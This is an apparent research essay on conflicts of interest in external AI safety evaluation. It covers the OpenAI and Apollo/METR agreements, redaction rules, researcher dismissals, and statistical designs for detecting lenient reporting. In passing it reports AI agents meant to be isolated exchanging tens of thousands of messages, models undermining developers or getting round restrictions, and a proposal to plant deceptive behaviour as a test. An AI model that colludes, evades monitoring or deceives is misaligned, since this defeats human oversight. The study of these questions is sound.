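OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a month after Anthropic's agreement with METR. The evaluators had more freedom to choose how they reported their conclusions than what they assessed.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Zvi, that this assessment was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

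None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which Zvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also reports that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it finds a problem in one, it may be able to tell only OpenAI. This could be a serious gap, because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not intended for release.

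Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. It will publish two reports describing its methods, conclusions and limitations, and name any questions it could not assess.

The rule against redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will usually rest on confidential evidence, which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove. OpenAI could therefore want a redaction for both reasons and truthfully cite only confidentiality. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and readers' ability to assess those conclusions, offers more protection because nobody has to prove OpenAI's motive.

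The terms are stricter for what Apollo learns by talking to employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team has stopped reading certain alarms. Before publishing this, Apollo would have to confirm it independently, for example from records, or get OpenAI to attest to it formally. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI refused and explain how this limited the conclusions, but presumably could not repeat what the engineer had said.

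This rule has some merit, because employees can misremember or exaggerate, and a careful evaluator would look for a second source anyway. However, one of the main advantages of working inside a company is hearing about problems nobody has written down. To ask for an attestation, Apollo must also tell OpenAI what it has heard, and in a small team managers might guess who said it.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

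On 1 October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired.

Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without explaining what he had said or done. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

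Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work, had asked the company to remove it, and later opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she reported immediately.

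OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific in its public statement, where it said its work required a high degree of trust. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct".

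OpenAI searched internally for a leak before the dismissals, according to The Wall Street Journal. On 1 September the news site The Information had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. Balesni said OpenAI named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information, and the three denied sharing any outside the company. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

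Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details, and the former employees have an interest in saying they were retaliated against. Both accounts could be partly right, since someone may break a confidentiality rule while pressing for more openness, and a company may enforce that rule more readily against a critic.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may already have made staff more cautious. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but the fear would be understandable. It would lower the detection rate, because staff would tell evaluators about fewer problems.

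In a letter quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. The researchers had feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but the November agreement shows that it did not.

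METR declined NPR's request for comment on the dismissals, according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ. An evaluator has ordinary reasons to stay out of another organisation's employment dispute, but METR also risked losing access if it took sides. Outsiders cannot tell how much that risk affected its decision.

### Damaging findings and possible suppression

The developers in these cases had considerable power over the reports, and the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged feeling pressure. But the public record contains no case of a developer suppressing a serious finding, or of an evaluator dropping one to please a developer.

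Several damaging findings did appear, which suggests that the evaluators were not trying only to please the developers. The Hugging Face investigators reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that most of the agents on the message board at the height of the attack had joined in. The Wall Street Journal credits their report with laying the groundwork for a national panic over AI safety. The developers also allowed METR to publish that OpenAI's monitoring had flaws and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

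The Hugging Face report is the weakest test of candour among these, because OpenAI had already disclosed the attack and could not have denied it. The monitoring review is a better test because the evaluators found flaws that were not publicly known. Those flaws became public, but only in outline.

No suppressed finding is known, but this is limited evidence that none exists, because successful suppression would leave little trace. The three former OpenAI employees might have been able to expose a case, and they had a reason to do so after losing their jobs. Zvi reports that they criticised the November terms for making it easy to hide things, which is a complaint about what OpenAI could do. They may also still have a duty to keep OpenAI's secrets.

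How likely outsiders are to notice an important redaction depends on what the evaluators may say about it.

| Assessment | What the developer may remove | What evaluators may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether it removed anything important, with a description where both sides agree on the wording |
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | Nothing independently |
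| METR's October assessment at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That redactions took place, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

If OpenAI had removed an important finding from the Hugging Face report, the investigators could have signalled that something was missing. They had no such right in the monitoring review, so the lack of complaints about that summary is much less reassuring. Neither arrangement would reveal whether the evaluators had softened a finding before OpenAI saw the draft.

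## How to test for selective reporting in AI evaluation

A single report on an AI developer can't show whether ties made the evaluator less candid, because nobody knows what the same evaluator would have written about a company it had no ties to. Testing this requires comparing many evaluations, as researchers have done for auditors, vehicle inspectors and election observers. A limited search of research papers found no study that compares AI evaluators' findings by their ties, though a few studies measure something similar.

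### The nearest existing evidence

The largest comparison of reporting by developers and by outsiders covers the social effects of AI, such as bias, privacy and energy use. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

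Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They included developers' reports regardless of subject, but found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so an outside paper was unlikely to score zero. But their interviews suggest that some developers deliberately avoid awkward subjects. One interviewee from a for-profit developer called the environment a touchy subject and said companies didn't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything".

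The study compares developers with outsiders and measures detail rather than candour. The researchers reviewed but excluded reports that UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research produced in cooperation with developers, because those reports dealt with other risks, such as biological ones. The study therefore doesn't cover the evaluators whose ties to developers are of most interest here.

A second data set, from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to comparing evaluations of the same model. It contains about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations, only one party had published a result. Both the developer and an outsider had reported on only 180 combinations. The data set also includes 181 groups of results in which several organisations had applied the same measure to the same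 model. In 94 of these groups, the scores differed by more than 5%.

Such frequent disagreement doesn't show that anyone was lenient. The 5% threshold ignores random variation between runs. For the 180 combinations, developers had published none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, so the two sides may have tested the models differently. Evidence of selective reporting would be a consistent bias in the developer's favour that grew with the evaluator's dependence on the developer.

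*SemVerBench* (2026) includes a small test of another conflict of interest. The benchmark measures how well language models understand the rules for which versions of a piece of software work together. Language models proposed many of its questions, so the researchers checked whether models did better on questions from their own maker's models. None had a statistically significant advantage, and Gemini did significantly worse on questions from its own family. But each model was tested on only 60 questions from its own family and 120 from the others, so the test could have missed a considerable advantage. Claude Opus, for example, scored 90.0% on questions from its own family and 86.9% on the others, a difference of 3 points with a margin of error of about 10.

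Most research on tech industry funding has not measured whether funded researchers report fewer problems. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers mostly cite one another, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) traced the industry ties of authors, editors and reviewers. There is more evidence from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry funding. This makes a similar effect in AI plausible, but its size could be very different for evaluators who need access more than money.

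### Why counting reported problems misleads

In a hypothetical example, a model has 100 problems. An evaluator with ties to the developer gets good access and finds 60 of them, but discloses only half of those. An evaluator without ties finds only 20 and discloses nearly all of them.

| | Tied evaluator | Untied evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Problems existing | 100 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 20% |
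| Problems found | 60 | 20 |
| Disclosure rate | 50% | 95% |
| **Problems reported** | **30** | **19** |
| Problems found but withheld | 30 | 1 |

The tied evaluator withheld 30 problems and the other withheld one, but readers who count the published problems will conclude that the tied evaluator was tougher, because its list is longer. If the 30 included the worst problems, its readers may know less about the danger than the other evaluator's readers.

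Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning the available data fit several explanations equally well. An evaluator that found 30 problems and disclosed all of them would have published the same number as the tied evaluator. Collecting more reports doesn't solve the problem, because each new count depends on its own unknown detection and disclosure rates.

Comparing two evaluators of the same model removes one unknown, the number of existing problems:

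**ratio of problems reported = ratio of detection rates × ratio of disclosure rates**

In the example, the tied evaluator detects problems at 3 times the other evaluator's rate and discloses those it finds at 0.53 times the other's rate. It therefore reports about 1.6 times as many problems, and readers see only that combined ratio. To isolate the effect of ties on disclosure, researchers have to measure detection separately or make it equal for both evaluators.

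### Comparing published reports

In a matched evaluation, evaluators with different ties to the developer assess the same model. Researchers would need each evaluator's report, a record of its ties, and confirmation that all the evaluators had the same model version, access and amount of time. If ties caused selective reporting, tied evaluators would report fewer or milder problems, mainly among the findings that embarrass the developer. If a tied evaluator also reported fewer of the findings that embarrass nobody, it was probably less thorough rather than less candid.

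The main confounder (another difference that could explain the result) is access to the model. Evaluators with ties often test a model before release, perhaps with its safeguards off. Those without ties usually have to wait for the released version, and the developer may have fixed some of the problems by then. Researchers could control for this by comparing only tests that anyone can run on the public version, but that would leave out findings about a company's internal systems, where ties probably matter more.

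Evaluators who think they are testing the same model may be testing different versions. Brundage and colleagues report that developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each tested the other's models. Reports of such tests could be a useful addition to a matched comparison, because a competitor benefits from finding faults. However, each company knew the other was testing its models too, which gave both a reason to be polite.

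If the evaluators also shared their complete lists of findings, researchers could estimate how many problems they had all missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. In the example, if the two evaluators searched independently, about 12 problems would be on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the lists, 60 and 20, and dividing by the 12 shared problems gives 100, the true total. In practice, both evaluators would tend to find the easy problems, so the lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

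Researchers could also study one evaluator before and after it acquires a tie, as others did when S&P began to charge the companies it rated. Apollo Research's move into selling monitoring tools in 2026 is one possible case. Researchers would need Apollo's reports from both periods, including reports on developers whose relationship with Apollo had not changed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator's reports on one developer list an average of 12 problems before the tie and 8 afterwards. Over the same period, the average in its reports on other developers falls from 12 to 11. The estimated effect of the tie is then 3 fewer problems per report, because the evaluator would probably have reported one fewer anyway. The main confounder is that a new tie often comes with new access or a different kind of assignment, which changes what the evaluator can find. The developer may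 also have chosen the evaluator because its reports were already becoming milder.

Clustering just below a limit helped to expose false readings in Gujarat, and it could be a warning sign in AI evaluation too. Developers' safety policies describe levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. If evaluators nudged results below these levels, few scores would fall just above them. To test for this, researchers would need many scores, each with a numerical limit that the developer had set beforehand.

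Few AI evaluations currently fit that description. Brundage and colleagues observe that the criteria for passing an evaluation are often implicit, and a verdict that a model has "plausibly" crossed a threshold can't be placed on a scale. As with the factories, honestly reported scores can also cluster if developers aim to just pass. The test would work better for simple percentages, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks, especially if an independent evaluator measured them again.

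### Finding out what evaluators left out

Researchers could directly estimate the share of findings an evaluator discloses by comparing its private report with the published version. For each finding, they would record how serious it was, how sensitive the details were and whether it reflected well on the developer. They would then check whether it was published, and in what words. Sensitivity is the main confounder, because describing a weakness in a safeguard is usually more dangerous than describing a strength. If an evaluator published 90% of its favourable findings but only 60% of equally sensitive unfavourable ones, selective reporting would be the most likely explanation.

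A good first test would compare METR and Redwood's private report on OpenAI's monitoring system with its public summary. A researcher bound by confidentiality could count the findings in each and publish only the totals. As a partial precedent, Brundage and colleagues report that METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

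This comparison misses anything the evaluator dropped before writing the private report. If evaluators gave someone else a dated list of planned tests before starting work, researchers could look for tests whose results never appeared. Such public plans seem to be rare. The *Evaluation Cards* data from Reuel and colleagues has no link to one for any of the 635 benchmarks.

Researchers could also plant flaws and count how many of them evaluators report. A neutral organiser might train a model to deceive its users in certain situations, disable part of a monitoring system, or add records of unanswered alarms. The organiser would not tell the evaluators what the flaws are. If evaluators with ties to the developer reported a smaller share of the planted flaws they found than evaluators without ties did, this would be evidence of selective reporting.

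Computer logs would help researchers distinguish the flaws evaluators came across from those they never reached. A factory inspector who walks past a blocked fire exit leaves no such record. Suppose the organiser plants 20 flaws, and the logs show that an evaluator's tests triggered 12 of them. If the evaluator reports only 6 of those 12, it missed or withheld the other 6. Its working notes might show whether it noticed them.

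The main confounder is that evaluators may suspect that a flaw was planted, which would give them a reason to report it eagerly, either to prove their competence or because it can't really embarrass the developer. The developer would probably have to help plant the flaws and might warn evaluators it liked. The organiser would also have to reveal the planted flaws before any evaluator published, so that the public did not read about invented dangers.

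Back-checks like those in Gujarat avoid this difficulty because they use real tests. A second team without ties to the developer would repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. If the first team's results were consistently more favourable to the developer than the second team's, that would suggest leniency.

Differences in skill between teams are the main confounder. A team that is better at drawing out a model's abilities will find more of its dangerous ones, even if the other team was honest. To test for bias in judgement alone, researchers could ask the second team to interpret the first team's transcripts without running new tests.

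Repeating tests has already exposed flattering results in AI research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers claiming that a type of training had improved models' reasoning. The papers had understated the models' performance before the training, which exaggerated the improvement. Careless testing may have been the cause, and the original researchers were assessing methods they favoured, not a company they depended on. But readers could not have detected the problem from the papers alone.

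Many AI evaluations would be difficult to repeat because information is missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), an open collection of evaluation results, 98% of entries omitted the platform the model ran on.

### Random assignment and blind coding

Developers choose their evaluators, and evaluators choose which ties to accept, so evaluators with ties may differ from those without them in many other ways. To address this, a neutral body could randomly assign qualified evaluators to developers and randomly decide whether the developer or a common fund paid them. Researchers would need reports from both groups on a known set of problems, such as planted flaws. If evaluators paid by developers disclosed a smaller share of the problems they found, their ties would be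 the likely cause.

With so few developers and evaluators, chance could still produce very unequal groups, and the result might depend on one unusually careful developer. An evaluator paid from the common fund might also hope for paid work later from the developer it assesses. That would make it behave more like the tied group, and the test would underestimate the effect.

Randomising what individual analysts believe about a model's origin would be easier. An evaluator could give all its analysts the same anonymous transcripts, telling half that the model came from a partner and the other half that it came from a company with no relationship to their employer. Moore and colleagues ran a similar experiment with auditors, using invented accounts. Such an experiment could show whether a relationship changes how analysts interpret evidence, but it could not capture pressure from negotiations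 over access or from a developer's lawyers.

Most of these designs need raters to judge how serious each finding is and how strongly the evaluator words it. In blind coding, the names of the evaluator and developer are removed from the texts, so the raters' opinions about particular organisations can't affect the ratings. Raters should rate the evidence separately from the conclusion, as Kelley's students did with election reports. If evaluators with ties to the developer draw milder conclusions than other evaluators do from equally serious evidence, that suggests leniency.

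The main confounder is an organisation's usual style. Some evaluators write cautiously about every developer, so researchers should compare each evaluator's reports on developers it depends on with its reports on others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* offers a practical model for rating the reports. Two people independently scored each item in a subset of 390 items, the raters discussed their disagreements, and a lead author settled them.

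A language model could rate reports more cheaply, but the choice of model matters. Afrasyab (2026) found in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* that medical AI can appear more or less safe depending on whether a human or a model from the same provider judges it. Researchers should therefore avoid using a developer's own model to rate reports about that developer, and should check a sample of any automated ratings by hand.

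### A test for progress bias

An evaluator can publish every problem it finds and still show progress bias. To test for this, researchers could check whether evaluators' conclusions follow improvement on the previous model once absolute results are held fixed. In its simplest form, the calculation is

**severity of conclusion = a + c × current failure rate − b × improvement since the previous model**

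Here *a* and *c* describe how severely evaluators normally judge a given failure rate. As in the formula for election observers, *b* is the credit they give for progress and should be zero.

Suppose two models each try to get round their restrictions in 8% of tests, while the first model's predecessor did so in 20% and the second model's in 3%.

| | Previous model | Current model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
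| Developer A | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Developer B | 3% | 8% | −5 points |

The two current models deserve the same conclusion by an absolute standard. If evaluators call A's model acceptable and B's worrying, and do the same across many such pairs, they are probably giving credit for progress. An evaluator with no ties might also reward progress to encourage safer models, so to attribute this pattern to ties, researchers would also have to show that *b* is larger for tied evaluators than for untied ones.

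The calculation requires a series of models that evaluators have tested in the same way, along with the test results and blind ratings of the evaluators' conclusions. Such a series is hard to get in AI because evaluators replace tests that have become too easy for newer models. Changing the test can make a model seem to improve or decline when its behaviour hasn't changed.

The main confounder is that a trend can be legitimate evidence. An evaluator that is also assessing the models a developer will build next has good reason to worry more about developer B, whose models are getting worse. Researchers should therefore rate only the evaluator's conclusions about the current model.

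Doubts about the 8% figure would not justify leniency towards A. A careful evaluator that used past results to fill gaps in the evidence would be harsher on the developer with the worse record, as with election observers.

An experiment could avoid most of these complications. Researchers could show analysts identical results for a current model and randomly vary what each analyst is told about the previous one.

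### How many reports a test would need

Suppose that untied evaluators disclose 90% of the problems they find and tied evaluators disclose 75%. Researchers usually design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The approximate number of findings needed in each group is

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.90 − 0.75)² ≈ 97**

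The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, allowing for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 100.

The calculation assumes that each finding is independent of the others, but findings in the same report went through the same negotiations and the same legal review. If a developer blocked one of them, it was more likely to have blocked others. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of findings by a design effect:

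**design effect = 1 + (findings per report − 1) × correlation within reports**

With ten findings per report and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The study then needs 280 findings in each group, or 28 reports per group and 56 in total.

| Fall in disclosure rate | Findings per report | Correlation within reports | Findings per group | Reports per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
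| 90% to 75% | 10 | 0.2 | 280 | 28 |
| 90% to 75% | 10 | 0.5 | 550 | 55 |
| 90% to 75% | 50 | 0.2 | 1,080 | 22 |
| 90% to 50% | 10 | 0.2 | 56 | 6 |

Longer reports add little statistical power. If findings within the same report had a correlation of 0.2, the study would need more than 20 reports per group, however many findings each contained. With a handful of reports, it could detect only a very large fall in disclosure.

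No complete count of published AI evaluations exists, but the known numbers are far below what the study would need. METR's list has fifteen reports. The three without company involvement all concern Chinese models, so comparing them with the rest could not separate the effect of ties from differences between developers. Charnock and colleagues described only two embedded evaluations up to September 2026, and METR and others have added a few since. Even a much longer list of published reports would not be enough, because the calculation also requires the findings that evaluators withheld.

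More reports may become available. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and indicate whether redactions affect the conclusions. One evaluator publishing quarterly would need seven years to produce 28 reports, while four evaluators would need less than two. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Illinois will require large developers to have an annual outside audit from 2028. If the law covered five developers, producing 56 audits would take more than eleven years.

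The number of evaluators matters as well as the number of reports. If one organisation wrote all 28 reports in the tied group and another wrote all 28 in the untied group, the study would be comparing two organisations, and their training or attitude to risk could explain any difference. Embedded evaluation also has no untied group, since every evaluator inside a developer depends on that developer for access. Researchers would have to compare evaluators with stronger ties to those with weaker ones, for example those that take a fee and those that don't.

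Experiments with individual analysts could produce data faster, but they also need many judgements to detect a small bias. An experiment would need about 460 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one among Moore's auditors (29% against 21%).

### What researchers could measure now

Researchers could begin by cataloguing published external evaluations, recording the model version, access given, findings, conclusions and any statement about redactions. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes items they could use to record the evaluator's ties to the developer, including how the developer selected the evaluator, what it paid, and what the contract and confidentiality agreements required. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that evaluators could declare conflicts of interest in a "Financial Incentive Statement", which would make some of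 this information easier to collect.

The catalogue should record each tie separately. *FLARE-AI* (2026) sorts evaluations into in-house, contracted and independent, but METR, which receives free computing but no fee, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

With such a catalogue, researchers could compare evaluators' own reports with developers' summaries of them in system cards. METR and Irregular have sometimes published more detail about their tests than the developer's system card contains. If system cards left out unfavourable findings more often than favourable ones of similar importance, developers would be summarising selectively. This comparison would reveal more about developers than about evaluators, but it avoids the identification problem because the evaluator's report shows what the evaluator found. The main confounder is length, since a system card can't include everything.

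Researchers could use the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that have results from both developers and outsiders to test whether developers' scores tend to be more favourable. The underlying records also label some evaluations as "collaborative", so researchers could check whether those scores fall in between. They would need to treat the labels cautiously, because the organisations describe their own relationships.

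A low score favours the developer on some benchmarks, such as those that test whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Researchers would also need to record whether the model's safeguards were on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that reporting only results with safeguards in place can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got round them.

Blinded raters could also read the existing reports and count how often a conclusion is milder than the evidence for it, how often it refers to improvement on the previous model, and how often the evaluator states whether redactions affected its conclusions. With so few reports, publishing every rating would be more useful than testing for statistical significance. Others could then add new reports to the data.

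Some evaluations would still be missing from these counts. According to Brundage and colleagues, for example, Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors. Researchers can't record the ties of those assessors. Developers that name their evaluators and let them publish may also pressure them the least. If so, the public reports would make ties look less harmful than they are.

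## Which safeguards act on which mechanism

Most proposals for making AI evaluators more independent borrow rules from financial auditing, drug approval or factory inspection. Each rule reduces only some of the pressures that can make an evaluator lenient. A common fund to pay evaluators, for example, would change little for METR, which takes no fees for its risk assessments but still needs developers to give it access to their next models.

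| Safeguard | Pressure it reduces | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Fear of losing the client to a milder rival | Fear of losing access, where access is voluntary |
| Pooled funding | Dependence on one developer's fee | Competition for clients, if developers still choose |
| Limits on other business | Hope of selling consulting or software | The evaluation fee and the need for access |
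| Rotation | Familiarity with the developer's staff | The organisation's wish to return |
| Conflict disclosure | Temptation to take on avoidable ties | Ties the evaluator can't avoid |
| Publication rights with visible redactions | The developer's power to suppress findings quietly | Softening before the developer sees a draft |
| Legal protection | Fear of a lawsuit | Fear of losing access or future work |
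| Checks on evaluators | Confidence that nobody will notice a lenient report | Bias that the checkers share |

### Who assigns and pays the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a fund administrator, rather than the developer, choose and pay the evaluators. Their plan covers independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund before any evaluation took place. Neither developers nor evaluators would help to run the fund.

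Evaluators would bid for each assignment by submitting a test plan. A committee would discard bids that fell short on method, security or expertise, then compare the prices of the rest. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick the replacement. The fund would pay in stages as the work progressed, with no extra money for a favourable report or a longer list of failures.

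The closest test of such a scheme is the Gujarat reform package, which cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Evaluators would still want more work under the scheme, but they would have to satisfy the fund to get it, and the fund would award work partly on how well their earlier assessments had done in quality reviews.

None of the precedents for collecting the money closely matches the plan. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the companies still run the trials. Listed companies in the United States pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts, and the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. Kalkar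 and Rumman Chowdhury, who helped write the proposal, have an interest in it because they work for Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could get work from a compulsory fund.

A voluntary fund would be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the first instalment coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. No single developer could then cut off an evaluator's pay, though the developers could collectively stop contributing. If each developer still chose its own evaluator, evaluators known for mild assessments would still attract work.

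Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers in high-stakes industries. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at its policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for evidence about a catastrophe that would far exceed that limit. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model because there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress away from payment by developers by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture directly.

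Central assignment also gives one body a lot of power. Developers would have good reason to court it, and a government that wanted to please them could appoint a friendly administrator. India's new rules for environmental auditors have raised the same worry. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public body approve the fund's budget and that independent accountants audit it every year. These checks would do more to prevent misuse of the money than to prevent bias in the choice of evaluators.

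### Other business, shares and former jobs

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has written a standard for frontier AI evaluations called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard bars payment that depends on the result, includes rules on independence, and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

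The forum's open letter of September 2026 set minimum conditions for evaluators working inside developers. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary, these evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties and rewards that depend on the outcome of the evaluation. Developers could apparently still give them free computing, as long as it did not depend on what they found.

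Evaluators wrote both documents for themselves. As with the election observers' declaration of principles, readers will learn little from a signature unless someone outside the forum checks compliance.

Brundage and colleagues go into more detail on shares and former jobs:

- **Shares.** The lead auditor should own no shares directly in the developer. Other members of the team may own some if they disclose them.
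- **Former employees.** Someone who has recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical part of its audit but should not lead it.
- **Consulting.** Audit firms should keep consulting strictly separate from their audits.

The first two rules are looser than they could be because many of the specialists own shares in AI companies, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. A lead auditor could also act as a front for a subcontractor who owns shares and does the real work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing. Many contributors to these rules work for evaluators, so they were partly deciding how strict their own rules would be.

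Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from evaluating a developer if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. This second rule would probably prevent Apollo Research from selling its monitoring tools to OpenAI while assessing OpenAI's monitoring. Judging by company audits, such rules are more certain to increase readers' trust than to make evaluators more candid.

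A limit on income from any one client is harder to apply. Other professions treat it as a concern when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator that worked equally for five frontier developers would get 20% of its income from each, and would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%. It could dilute each share by taking on other kinds of work, although consulting for the same developers would create a new tie. According to Reuters, developers were discussing a ban on working inside two companies at once, which would make the limit even harder to meet.

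### Rotation

Rotation replaces evaluators before they grow too close to the people they assess. Factory auditors who returned to the same site recorded about 4% fewer violations, so the possible gain from rotation is modest.

Rotation may also help because the newcomer re-examines what the predecessor accepted. In 2014 Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied Chinese audit partners who had to hand over their clients after a fixed period. Departing partners in their final year and successors in their first year both required more corrections to a client's accounts. The departing partners may have been correcting problems before someone else saw their work.

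Rotation could replace individual evaluators or whole organisations. If METR replaced the staff it has inside Anthropic, the newcomers would have no friends there, but METR would still want to keep its access. Replacing METR with another organisation would reduce that incentive, if METR couldn't expect to return. Few organisations could take over, though. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialist evaluators and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, with 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research. If Apollo has not grown since, its team of six at OpenAI is about a third of the organisation.

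Newcomers may also find fewer problems. METR said that some of the weaknesses it discovered at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. Each change of team also exposes the developer's secrets to more people. As an easier substitute, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluator staff who don't work inside the developer review the embedded team's findings. These reviewers have fewer friendships to protect, though they share their organisation's interest in being invited back.

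A cooling-off period addresses the hope of a future job. It would bar evaluators from joining a developer they had assessed, or one of its competitors, for a fixed time, as rules in banking supervision and auditing do. This may discourage some people from becoming evaluators. It also would not change the outlook that evaluators share with developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite work describing the two groups as members of the same social circles with similar ideas about which AI risks matter.

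### Disclosing conflicts

Disclosure leaves a tie in place, so its value depends on how evaluators and readers respond. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could study the jars more closely advised them on the value. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

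| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, without the student knowing | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, with the student knowing | About $24 | About $18 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the students knew about the conflict. The students discounted the advice, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, or because giving a warning makes them feel freer to pursue their own interests.

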